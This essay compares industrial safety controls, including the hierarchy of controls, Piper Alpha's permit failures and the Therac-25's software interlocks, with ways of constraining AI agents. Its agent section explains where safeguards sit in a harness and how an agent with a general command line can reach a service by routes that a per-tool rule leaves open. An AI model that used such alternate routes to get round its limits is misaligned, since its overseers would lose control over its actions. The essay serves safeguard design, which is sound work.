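# Procedural controls and physical interlocks as models for constraining AI agents

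## Procedures, interlocks and the hierarchy of controls

An industrial mixer can injure anyone who reaches into it while the blades turn. Its owner can put a sign on the lid that reads "do not open while running", or fit a lid that stays locked until the blades stop. Both express the same rule. The sign protects people only if they read it, believe it and have time to wait. The locked lid protects them even if they ignore the rule, at least until someone finds a way round the lock.

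Much of industrial safety depends on this difference, which now matters for AI agents too. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools to run commands, send messages or operate instruments. Whoever deploys an agent can tell it never to delete a database, or can give it no means of deleting one.

### Three terms

The sign is a procedural control, a safeguard that works only if a person or agent follows it each time. Permits, checklists and written instructions are also procedural controls. They cost little, are easy to change, and can cover hazards that nobody knows how to engineer away.

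The locked lid is an interlock, a mechanism that prevents an action unless a stated safe condition holds. The international standard for interlocks on machine guards, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), covers two arrangements. In the weaker one, opening the guard sends the machine a command to stop. In the stronger one, called guard locking, the guard stays shut until the danger has passed. A mixer whose blades coast for ten seconds after the power goes off needs guard locking.

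Some interlocks need no electronics. In a simple trapped-key system, one key works both the power switch and the door. The switch releases the key only in the "off" position, and the door lock holds it while the door is open, so nobody can have the power on while the door is open unless there is a second key. ISO counts uncontrolled spare keys among the everyday means of defeating an interlock, along with coins, adhesive tape, string and wire. Taping down a door switch, for example, makes the machine behave as if the door were shut.

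A third term, "hard constraint", is therefore useful for a limit that holds whatever the agent decides, because the agent has no way to carry out the forbidden action. Whether an interlock is a hard constraint depends on what else the person or agent can reach. If the only spare key is in the site manager's safe, the trapped-key door is a hard constraint for the night shift but only an inconvenience for the manager.

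In Britain, *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* require that a machine guard "not be easily bypassed or disabled". *Introduction to machinery safety*, from the country's safety regulator, HSE, warns employers that an inconvenient safeguard may encourage workers to override it, and advises them to find out why this happens. A bypass, which means switching off or working around a safeguard with or without permission, often starts as an attempt to get the job done.

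### The five levels

The hierarchy of controls ranks ways of dealing with a hazard in order of preference. The best-known version, *Hierarchy of Controls* from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), has five levels.

1. **Elimination** removes the hazard altogether. The magazine Safety+Health describes an incident at a sampling station, after which the investigators looked at training, protective equipment and the layout of the station. Its writer wonders whether anyone asked if the worker needed to take the sample at all. If the answer is no, the hazard can go.
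2. **Substitution** swaps the hazard for something safer, as when a printing works replaces solvent-based inks with plant-based ones. The substitute can bring risks of its own, which the employer has to compare with the old ones.
3. **Engineering controls** keep the hazard away from the worker by means of barriers, ventilation or changes to the equipment. The mixer's locked lid belongs here.
4. **Administrative controls** change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks or limits on who may enter an area. A permit-to-work, the formal written system that authorises a hazardous job and states its precautions, is one of these; the oil platform Piper Alpha had such a system.
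5. **Personal protective equipment** is what the worker wears, such as a respirator on someone who has to enter a dusty silo.

The order reflects how much each control depends on human effort. According to NIOSH, the top three levels control exposure "without significant human interaction", while the bottom two need "significant and ongoing effort by workers and their supervisors". A respirator, for example, protects a worker only if someone chooses the right model, the worker wears it correctly on every shift, someone else inspects it and replaces it when it wears out, and a supervisor keeps checking that all this happens. A ventilation duct also needs maintenance, but it protects workers without requiring each of them to do anything.

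Engineering controls can cost more to install but tend to cost less to run, especially where they protect many people. Elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process and the cheapest to include in a new one. According to NIOSH, a good engineering control prevents users from tampering with it, requires little effort from them, and does not interfere with their work. The last criterion directly affects whether users will try to bypass the control.

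British law requires employers to follow a similar ranking. Under *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998*, an employer must enclose dangerous parts with fixed guards as far as is practicable. The employer may use other guards and protection devices only where fixed guards are not practicable, and jigs, holders and push-sticks only where those are not practicable either. The employer must also provide information, instruction, training and supervision as necessary, but training is no defence for an employer who could have fitted a guard.

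### How good is the evidence?

The hierarchy's order needs to be checked against injury rates, however plausible it sounds. Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) made a broad attempt to do this in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a Campbell systematic review of 100 studies of 120 interventions, from safety campaigns to redesigned machinery. They concluded that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches do, especially when workers do not have to decide whether to use them.

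The main result is an odds ratio of 0.28 for engineering controls over follow-up periods of up to a year. An odds ratio compares the odds of injury with and without the safeguard. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a smaller number means fewer injuries. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.75, so engineering controls fairly clearly reduced injuries, though the size of the reduction is uncertain. For teaching and awareness-raising over the same period, the odds ratio was 0.90, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.46 that easily includes 1, meaning no effect.

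Several hospitals introduced syringes and other devices designed to prevent needle injuries. In two studies where the hospital removed the old devices, injury rates fell to 20% and 49% of their former level. A Texas hospital left the old devices within reach, and its rate fell only to 78%. The hospitals and equipment differed, so the comparison is loose, but the most likely explanation is that some staff at the Texas hospital kept using the devices they were used to.

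Another comparison comes from logging in West Virginia. Companies that replaced some of their chainsaw work with tree-cutting machines had an odds ratio of 0.27 compared with the rest of the industry. A state safety initiative for loggers, which combined eight hours of training for company representatives with site visits and incentives, had an odds ratio of 1.00.

The evidence beyond this is thin. The figure of 0.28 appears to rest on only two studies, one of containers for used needles and one of safer knives for opening boxes, and the knife study's result was not statistically significant on its own. A randomised trial of safer injection needles found a weaker effect of 0.72, which was also not significant. Dyreborg and colleagues describe the effect in the first year as strong in one place and moderate in another.

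Dyreborg and colleagues also tried to measure how much it matters whether a control depends on the worker's choice. Among studies that tracked injuries over time, the pooled odds ratio was 0.55 for controls that need a worker's action and 0.58 for controls that do not. They interpret this as a sign that controls that need no action work better, because only that group's confidence interval excludes 1. That seems generous, since the two estimates are nearly the same. Comparisons like the one between the hospitals give more support for removing the worker's choice.

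The review has a bigger gap lower down the hierarchy. Dyreborg and colleagues found only two evaluations of administrative controls, one on preventing robberies in small liquor stores and one on precautions among critical care nurses, and judged the evidence insufficient. The review therefore shows that engineering controls work better than training and campaigns, but it offers almost no evidence on how well permits and checklists work. It also covers injuries such as needle pricks and strained backs far more than explosions. Only four of the studies looked at deaths, and none came from the offshore industry. The search ended in July 2015, and the review rated 42% of the interventions as low quality.

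Two further results complicate the ranking. The first concerns lockout/tagout, the US rule for isolating equipment from its sources of energy or material so that people can work on it safely. Under lockout, a worker fixes a padlock to the switch or valve, and nobody can turn the machine back on until the padlock comes off. This is a highly physical safeguard, but it works only if someone fits the padlock. An evaluation of the rule found no detectable effect on deaths in manufacturing (adjusted odds ratio 1.05), and the researchers suspected that many firms did not comply.

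The second concerns eye protection among metal workers in Norway. One employer made it compulsory and dismissed people who ignored two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours, and the improvement was still there ten years later. Protective equipment sits at the bottom of the hierarchy, but its success here fits NIOSH's reasoning well enough, because the measure needed continuing effort and this employer kept making it. The evidence is a simple before-and-after count from a single workplace.

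More recent work has not filled the gaps. RAND Europe's report for Lloyd's Register Foundation, *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), surveys 53 reviews published from 2015 onward. Twelve deal with education and training and only four with technology and engineering. The RAND team describes the evidence as sparse and too varied to support firm conclusions.

Another objection, this one of principle, is that the hierarchy may not suit a new field. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, examined 42 safety measures that clinical teams in four NHS hospitals had planned after searching their own wards for hazards. Under NIOSH's scheme, 35 were administrative, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution. Liberati and colleagues suspect that this reflects a poorly fitting scheme rather than hospitals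 being bad at safety. The scheme puts a lecture and an immersive team simulation in the same weak category because both are "training", and it does not account for whether a measure suits the particular hazard or whether the organisation will keep it going. Liberati and colleagues would prefer an unranked list of strategies.

The complaint about crude categories is fair, but the study by Liberati and colleagues does not show that the administrative measures worked, because it counted plans and did not measure harm to patients. One of their examples also shows how unclear the categories can be. A hospital installed prescribing software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it, and they class this as an engineering control. The software guarantees that a check takes place, but it cannot ensure that the pharmacist reads the prescription instead of clicking through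 it.

Safeguards tend to work better when they leave less to the choice of the person they constrain. This principle is narrower than the five-level pyramid and probably more useful. A safeguard's level is only a rough guide to how much it leaves to choice. A patient hoist, for example, is an engineering control, but it does nothing if nurses keep lifting patients by hand. Assessing any safeguard therefore requires asking who has to do what, each time, for it to work. The hierarchy of controls that McDermid and colleagues have proposed for AI needs the same care.

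### How an agent's action reaches the world

An ordinary chatbot stops after answering a question, but Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) describes an agent as receiving a goal and then directing its own process and choice of tools with little human input. An agent can do this because of its harness, which United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and has effects outside itself.

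A language model can only propose actions, such as deleting a file, because all it produces is text. It does so with a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and states what to do with it. The harness reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then produces another call or a final answer. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent Codex, presents this cycle as the core of every AI agent.

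A short request can set off many turns of the agent's loop. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a user who asks Codex to fix a bug in a login module. The agent may read several files, run the tests, edit the code, run the tests again, correct a formatting error and run them once more. The model does the reasoning at each step, and the harness executes the commands and manages the permissions. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) reports that the Codex harness can run with different models. A permission rule in the harness therefore stays in place when someone changes the model, but good habits from the old model's training do not carry over.

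Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old test files from its cloud storage. The table traces one deletion from request to effect and marks where a safeguard can be placed.

| Stage | What happens | Where a safeguard can sit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The user states the task. The harness adds standing rules, earlier messages and a list of tools. | Written rules in that text, such as "never touch customer data" |
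| Model | The model produces a tool call to delete a certain folder. | Training that makes harmful calls less likely |
| Harness | The harness reads the call and passes it on or refuses it. | Permission rules; an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse the action; a classifier, a model that judges each proposed action |
| Tool | A program carries out the call on some computer. | Limits on what the tool can do; a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system or the network enforces |
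| Credential | The program presents a password, key or token to the storage service. | The scope of the credential: which data it opens and for which operations |
| World | The service deletes the folder. | Checks within the service, or within the equipment where the agent operates a machine; backups, which limit the loss afterwards |

Some actions skip part of the path. An agent that edits a file on the user's own laptop, for example, may need no credential. When a task does need one, the harness can supply it; ZenML, a software company that keeps a database of such systems, includes this among the jobs of a production harness. An agent with access to a general command line can often reach the same service in several ways, so a rule attached to one tool leaves the other routes open. As with the spare key to the mixer, a second route can make a firm limit soft even if nobody changes the limit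 itself.

Developers already argue about which of these points deserve the most trust. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* divides the system into model, harness, tools and environment, and warns that a well-trained model can still go wrong because of a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company wants fixed limits on an agent's files, network and execution environment, rather than relying only on permission prompts or the model's training. It has also had to revise some of those limits after they failed.

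On its engineering pages, Anthropic separates how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage has grown with agents' access. The company writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine.

The comparison with the factory is imperfect because workers who ignore the sign on the mixer risk injuring their own hands, while an agent that deletes the wrong folder loses nothing and the harm falls on someone else. The agent is both the worker who must follow the rule and the machine from which others need protection. We need cases and experiments to find out how much a written rule can achieve under those conditions.

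Anyone who deploys an agent therefore faces two questions. The first is which of its safeguards depend on a person or a model following them each time. The second is why those safeguards weaken when the work is urgent, when the same request has come up many times, or when a machine has taken over most of the job.

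## Piper Alpha: permits without locked valves

On the evening of 6 July 1988, operators on the oil and gas platform Piper Alpha, about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, tried to bring a standby pump back into service. They did not know that a valve was missing from its pipework. The explosion and fires that followed killed 167 men, more than any other accident in the offshore oil industry. Piper Alpha had a permit-to-work system to keep people from starting equipment that was under maintenance, but it had no locks on the valves that fed the pump.

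Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, which sat for 180 days. HSE hosts his report, *The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster*, which came out in November 1990.

### How a permit is meant to work

HSE recommends permits for jobs that need more care than an ordinary instruction provides, such as welding, entering a vessel or cutting into a pipe that carries something hazardous. A responsible person assesses the job and writes down what the crew will do, when they will do it and which parts of the plant are safe. The crew sign to show that they understand the risks and precautions. The paperwork lists every isolation the job needs. The oil and gas producers' association IOGP (2018) also asks the crew and the person authorising the work to meet at the site before the job starts and confirm that every isolation is in place.

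During the job, the permit should hang where operators can see which equipment is out of use. If the job outlasts the shift, the crew suspends the permit, leaves the equipment in a safe state and gives the next shift clear instructions. The last stage is closure, for which Occidental, the platform's operator, required maintenance and operations staff to meet, inspect the work site and sign off the permit together, according to *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018).

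HSE calls permits a means of communication and warns that issuing one does not by itself make a job safe. Each stage of the permit process passes information from one person to another, and if any is missing, the next person can be wrong about the state of the plant.

### From the missing valve to the explosion

Two pumps, A and B, pushed condensate (a liquid made mostly of propane) into the platform's main oil line. One normally ran while the other was on standby. Each had a relief valve, which opens to let fluid escape if the pressure climbs too high. Pump A's valve was one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away.

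On 6 July staff shut down pump A for maintenance under one permit. Because the pump was out of use, a crew removed its relief valve for testing early that afternoon, under a second permit. They almost certainly covered the open pipe with a blind flange, a metal disc that bolts onto the end of a pipe. Nobody tested the flange for leaks, and Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* suggests that the crew tightened its bolts only by hand, because they expected to refit the valve before the end of the shift.

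By evening the valve was ready, but no crane was available to lift it back into place. The crew left the job for the next day, and their supervisor suspended the permit. Work on pump A itself had not begun.

At about 21.45 pump B shut down, and the operators could not restart it. Condensate was still collecting in the vessel upstream. Steve Rae, an electrician who survived, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018) that an operator tried to start pump A to keep the whole platform from losing power. The operators knew that pump A was down for maintenance and that the maintenance had not started, so Macleod and Richardson think it was not unreasonable to consider restarting it.

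Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*, summarises witnesses' evidence to the inquiry. A production supervisor came into the control room, collected a permit for pump A and signed it off. The maintenance supervisor signed it a little later. Condensate then probably reached the loose flange on the floor above. A gas alarm went off there a minute or two before the explosion, and an operator climbed up to investigate. The gas ignited at about 22.00. According to Macleod and Richardson, the inquiry thought as little as 30 kg of condensate had escaped, over about thirty seconds.

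The blast knocked down firewalls that could resist fire but not an explosion, and started a large oil fire. At about 22.20 the fire burst a high-pressure gas pipeline from a neighbouring platform, and two more gas lines failed over the next hour. Many of the crew had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters, which could not land because of the smoke. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two crew members of a rescue boat.

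The night shift had several ways to find out that pump A had no relief valve. The table draws on Human Factors 101, Macleod and Richardson, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Building Process Safety Culture* (2005), which summarises the Cullen report.

| Way of finding out | What it relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the pump's permit | Paper | Neither permit mentioned the other |
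| Taking back the suspended valve permit | Conversation | The supervisor found the operations staff deep in discussion, wrote "SUSP" on the permit and left it on a desk |
| Shift handover | Memory and conversation | The outgoing shift mentioned the pump work but not the valve |
| Reading the logs | Memory and paper | Nobody had entered the valve job in the control room log or the maintenance log |
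| Looking up suspended permits | Paper, and a reason to look | Suspended permits were in the safety office, in files arranged by trade instead of by location |
| Looking at the pipework | Someone going upstairs | The flange was hard to see from the pump |

Accounts differ on where the permits were that night. Macleod and Richardson place the suspended permits in the safety office, while in Sylvester-Evans's summary, witnesses saw a supervisor pick up pump A's permit in the control room. Rae said the valve permit was not in the proper tray. In each version, the valve permit did not reach the people who decided to use the pump.

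The operators dealt with the permit they knew about, and two supervisors signed it, so they differ from a worker who ignores the sign on the mixer. A procedure can fail even when the people at the last step are trying to follow it, because they can act only on the information that has reached them. Likewise, an AI agent can obey every instruction it receives and still fail because a crucial one never reached it.

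### The missing physical barrier

To bring pump A back, someone had to restore its electrical power, reconnect the air supplies to the valves on either side of it, and open those valves with buttons on a panel next to the pump. Macleod and Richardson list three common protections that were absent.

The simplest physical safeguard is a lock on each closed valve, so that nobody can open it without the key. Another is a spade, which Offshore Norge, a Norwegian industry body, defines as a metal plate inserted between two flanges. The plate blocks the flow even if someone opens the valve. The third is double block and bleed, which uses two closed valves in a row with an open drain between them. If the first valve leaks, the fluid runs out through the drain before it can reach the second.

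Staff had isolated pump A less securely. Sylvester-Evans reports that the Crown, which presented evidence to the inquiry, concluded that staff had probably cut off the pump electrically and mechanically but had not fitted a spade. Anyone who believed the pump was ready could undo that isolation in the time available.

JPT's *Process Safety* (2018), a retrospective in a petroleum engineering magazine, maintains that the disaster would not have occurred if staff had positively isolated the pump, for example with a spade. It also argues that a properly run permit system would have prevented the leak. Both may be true, since either measure could have prevented the disaster. At 21.45, however, the permit system had to get word of the relief valve to the right person within minutes, whereas a spade would have held back the condensate even if nobody on the night shift had heard about the valve.

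The claim about the spade depends on the inquiry having found the right cause. Most of the physical evidence sank, and nobody who saw the leak survived, so Lord Cullen could name only the most likely explanation. Sylvester-Evans describes a rival theory, in which solids called hydrates formed in the condensate, stopped pump B and then blocked the pipe beyond its relief valve, which failed under the pressure. A spade on pump A would not have prevented that. The Crown considered the theory technically feasible but thought the survivors' evidence counted against it. Another possibility was that vapour ignited inside pump A's relief line and blew off a properly fitted flange. A spade would probably have prevented this by keeping condensate out of the line.

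It is also unclear whether a stricter isolation rule would have put a spade there. The inquiry spent a long time on whether staff had shut down pump A for routine maintenance or to repair its coupling, because some of them would have isolated it differently for the two jobs. The physical barrier therefore depended on someone's judgement earlier in the day, much as lockout depends on a worker fitting the padlock.

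Even a lock fitted for the pump job might have come off when the supervisors signed off the pump permit, since they believed that no work on the pump had begun and would have had little reason to leave it in place. IOGP's current rules address this case by requiring crews to identify and lock each job independently when two tasks need isolation at the same point. IOGP also rejects warning tags used without a device that holds back the energy.

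If Piper Alpha had followed that rule, the operators could have removed the pump crew's lock and found a second one, belonging to a job that nobody had mentioned to them. They would have had to find its owner or break the lock. A spade would have delayed them further, because removing one means unbolting the pipework, and the explosion came only about fifteen minutes after pump B failed. If the inquiry was right about the cause, separate positive isolation for the valve job would very probably have prevented the release, while a single lock for the pump job would have been less certain to do so.

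Occidental could also have used a control higher up the hierarchy by shutting down production during the maintenance. According to Rae, the platform would typically have shut down for three to six weeks in summer to test its relief valves, but in 1988 Occidental did the work while production continued because demand and income were too high to stop. With production shut down, the operators would have had no reason to restart a condensate pump that night.

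### A procedure that people had stopped following

The failures of 6 July were not unusual for the platform. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's summary, permits often lacked signatures or gas test results. Operations staff often suspended or closed permits without inspecting the site, and maintenance supervisors left permits on the control room desk when they should have returned them in person. The summary quotes a description of the procedure as "knowingly and flagrantly disregarded".

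Macleod and Richardson attribute some of this to timing. Maintenance staff were supposed to inspect the site and sign off permits with the operators at the end of the shift, when the operators were busy with their own handover. The two groups gradually stopped meeting, and maintenance staff signed the permits alone.

An accident that killed a contract rigger on Piper Alpha on 7 September 1987 had already exposed weaknesses in the permit system and shift handover. The company pleaded guilty in the legal proceedings that followed, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, but made no substantive improvements to the permit system. Early the next year, a senior maintenance technician raised concerns about permits at a meeting at corporate headquarters.

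Managers were unlikely to discover the problem. The lead safety operator monitored the permit system and reported no difficulties. Management did not check independently and assumed that all was well because they heard no bad news. A skipped inspection is also harder to notice than a missing padlock, which anyone walking past the valve can see, because the signed form looks like any other.

Lord Cullen's inquiry found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that people did not comply with it, that they had not been adequately trained, and that nobody monitored it. The finding that the procedure itself was inadequate weakens JPT's claim that proper implementation would have been enough. Staff could have followed every rule about storing suspended permits and still had them in another office, filed by trade. However, the rules did require a joint inspection at the end of the day shift, which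 might well have revealed the missing valve.

Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The central one led to regulations in 1992 that require each offshore operator to identify the hazards of its own installation and show that it has reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. A minister told Parliament that Lord Cullen thought a standard permit system for the whole industry was neither necessary nor practicable, and that he had asked companies to make their systems more alike instead (Hansard, *Offshore installations*). Lord Cullen also wanted auditors to examine what people do as well as what the written procedure requires.

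### The fire pumps

Piper Alpha also had an automatic safeguard that its staff routinely switched off. The fire pumps drew in seawater and could start automatically, but they could also pull in a diver working near the intakes. This had happened some years earlier, although the diver survived. Staff therefore switched the pumps to manual whenever divers were in the sea. Macleod and Richardson report that diving was so frequent that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time.

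The intakes had grilles, but the pumps could still pull in and seriously injure any diver within about five metres. Other platforms kept in close contact with their divers and overrode the automatic start only while divers were working close to an intake. Piper Alpha's practice went beyond company policy, and a 1983 fire protection audit had recommended ending it.

On the night of the explosion, someone had to reach the pumps to start them. Men tried, but smoke and flames stopped them, and the platform's own system put no water on any of the fires. A safeguard that should have worked automatically had become a procedural control, and the fire made the procedure impossible to carry out.

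It is hard to say how many lives the water would have saved. The Center for Chemical Process Safety notes that about half the sprinkler heads in the worst-affected module were blocked when tested in May 1988, and that much of the pipework was badly corroded. The explosion may also have damaged the water main. Water could not have put out the oil fires by itself, but Macleod and Richardson think it might have cooled the structure and the pipelines, and so prevented or at least delayed the rupture of the first gas line. The manual setting removed that chance, which the blocked heads and corroded pipes had already reduced.

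### How common were permit failures?

HSE was already worried about permits before Piper Alpha. Its 1987 report *Dangerous Maintenance* examined incidents in the chemical industry. *A Survey of Permit-to-Work Systems and Forms* (Riley and Weyman, 1995) cites the report's two main figures. Maintenance was involved in 30% of all reported incidents, and inadequate or missing permit systems were implicated in 20% of those maintenance incidents, which works out to about 6% of the total.

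Looser versions of this statistic make the problem look larger. In Riley and Weyman's own abstract, the 20% becomes "over 20%". It is also a share of maintenance incidents, and reading it as a share of all incidents more than triples the actual proportion in which permits were implicated. The figures combine sites where a permit system failed with sites that had none. They also exclude jobs that went well, so they cannot show how often permits fail.

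Riley and Weyman studied how permits worked in practice by interviewing 50 fitters, supervisors and managers at 19 British chemical companies, each with fewer than 250 employees. They chose smaller firms partly because they expected more problems there, so the results may not describe the whole industry. Still, they found several of the same weaknesses as at Piper Alpha.

Seventeen of the companies had a formal step for handing back a permit at the end of a job, but staff often skipped it, and some fitters went home with permits still in their pockets. In 70% of responses, the permit did not deal with interactions between overlapping jobs, the same failure that occurred with the pump and its relief valve on Piper Alpha. About a third of those interviewed had received no permit training. Thirty-five percent of fitters thought they would go ahead without checking if a job turned out to differ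 from the permit, though hardly any of their supervisors and managers expected this.

Almost all the permit forms (95%) had a space for precautions, but only 20% had one for identifying the hazards. The person issuing the permit often identified hazards mentally, so the quality of that step depended on which questions they thought to ask. Some issuers wrote "gloves and goggles" on every permit without really considering the job.

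Requiring more permits did not necessarily help. Five companies required a permit for every job, even changing light bulbs. Riley and Weyman warn that workers then come to see the system as an obstruction. Delay was already the most frequent complaint, partly because the people who could authorise permits were hard to find. In some cases the paperwork was "catching up" with work that had already begun.

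HSE's main guidance on permits, HSG250, applies to every industry that uses them. Its shorter list of principles, which refers readers to HSG250, addresses many of the faults on Piper Alpha. Under these principles, companies should link related permits, display them so that staff can check which equipment is isolated or under maintenance, and have a process for handing the plant back when work is complete.

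Riley and Weyman found that authorisers usually issue most permits at the start of the day or shift. HSE also tells companies to prepare for people breaking the rules when permits pile up at that time, and to spread the work out or provide more authorisers. Some companies in the survey had the night shift prepare the next day's permits. But Riley and Weyman point out that with more authorisers, more people need an accurate and current picture of the plant.

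Isolation failures are still one of the main causes of oil and gas releases on British offshore installations, according to HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025). Scott Templeton, a principal specialist inspector, blames people who do not follow procedures, rather than the written procedures themselves, but his colleagues' findings suggest that the documents are partly at fault too. Some companies' selection tools allow weaker isolation than HSE's guidance requires, and some plant drawings do not match the pipework. Electronic permit systems could make related jobs easier to find, but they have encouraged staff to copy and paste old risk assessments.

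Inspectors also found operators carrying out complex isolations on running plant instead of waiting for a shutdown, a choice like the one Rae described on Piper Alpha. HSE's main remedy is for everyone, from senior managers to the crew, to commit to following the procedures every time. It also asks companies whether they repair problem valves and consider plant changes that would make isolation less risky. Those measures would make safety depend less on that commitment.

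## Therac-25: software in place of hardware interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Unlike Piper Alpha, which relied on a paper procedure without a locked valve to back it up, the Therac-25 had automatic checks that ran whether or not the operator remembered them. But the most important checks were part of the same software that ran the machine.

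In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. They had little direct information about how the manufacturer, AECL, developed its software, so they inferred most of what they wrote about that process from letters and testimony.

### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow beam. For shallow tumours, it sent the electrons directly into the patient at a low current, while magnets swept the beam back and forth to spread the dose. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target that converted them into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays but absorbed much of their energy, so this mode needed about 100 times as much beam current.

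A rotating turntable carried the equipment for both modes. One position put the scanning magnets in the beam's path, and another put the X-ray target and filter there. A third held a mirror and a light that showed the operator where the beam would fall, and the machine was never meant to fire in that position. If the machine produced the current for X-rays while the turntable was in either of the other two positions, a concentrated beam could reach the patient with no target or filter in the way.

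AECL, a company owned by the Canadian government, had built two earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with the French firm CGR. Both were older machines with a computer added for convenience. They could work without it, and they kept their hardware interlocks. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits to monitor the scanning of the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and chose not to duplicate all this hardware. The software positioned the turntable, checked its position and turned on the beam.

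In March 1983, AECL produced a safety analysis that left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not wear out. AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, but gave no justification for either number.

### Six overdoses

The doses below are in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, and a whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it. All the figures are estimates, because the dose varied greatly between machines when clinics re-created the faults.

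| Accident | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | The patient lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; the patient died of cancer that November |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Skin grafts and minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis, and death after five months |
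| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | Over 4,000; AECL measured 25,000 in a re-creation | Death after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Death in April from related complications; the patient already had terminal cancer |

Leveson and Turner trace both Tyler accidents to one software fault and the last Yakima accident to another. Nobody established the causes of the first three accidents, although the one in Hamilton closely resembles the last Yakima accident.

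### An edit within eight seconds

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. This was a common mistake because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return to skip through the other entries. The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned on the beam.

The software consisted of several tasks that ran at the same time and shared data. According to Leveson and Turner, who worked from AECL's own description, the fault developed as follows:

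1. The setup task read the "x" and loaded the settings for an X-ray beam. It then began to adjust the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
2. The task should have looked for edits throughout those eight seconds. Because of a programming error, it looked only while it was setting the first magnet.
3. The operator reached the bottom of the screen, and the keyboard task marked the prescription as complete. She then went back, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom before the eight seconds were up.
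4. Another task read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.
5. The setup task finished with the magnets, found the prescription marked as complete and moved on. It never reloaded the beam settings.

The machine then fired with the beam set for X-rays and the turntable set for electrons. The software appears to have had no check that the two settings matched.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. It appeared only when someone edited quickly, and the Tyler operator had become fast with practice. After the second accident there, she and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out the sequence by trial and error. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained how fast to type.

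### A counter that rolled over to zero

At Yakima in January 1987, the operator turned the turntable to the mirror position to check how the patient was lying. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to the treatment position.

While the machine waited for this command, a setup routine ran several hundred times, each time adding one to a variable called Class3. The program checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero. Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 brought it back to zero. The program therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator gave the command during one of these passes, and the machine fired its full beam with the mirror in place of the target.

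AECL fixed the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed non-zero value instead of adding to it. Leveson and Turner describe this fault too as a type of race condition. A course handout from NYU (2026) condenses the code into a single loop and disputes that description, because the loop fails even when nothing else is running. In this simplified version, a tester who pressed the button at random moments would trigger the fault about once in 256 tries.

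AECL had already changed the turntable check after the Hamilton accident. It suspected one of the three small switches that reported the turntable's position, so it changed the design to tolerate the failure of any one switch. It claimed that this made the machine at least five orders of magnitude safer, but the change did not help on passes when the program did not check the switches.

In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a device to check the turntable's position independently of the computer. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986. AECL had still not fitted one when the Yakima machine overdosed a patient in January 1987.

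### The same fault in the Therac-20

The Therac-20 contained the same software fault that caused the Tyler accidents. Students trained on one of these machines at the University of Chicago, where the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class arrived. This could happen three times a week and then stop for months. New students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. After hearing about Tyler, Borger found that certain editing sequences blew the fuses, and he traced the cause to the same fault. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, and nobody was hurt.

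This is the closest the case comes to a natural experiment. It covers only the editing fault, and the two machines differed in other ways, but it is still strong evidence because Borger could see how the circuits stopped the beam each time. The circuits monitored the scanning of the beam, so they did not need to detect the bug and would have responded in the same way to a different programming error.

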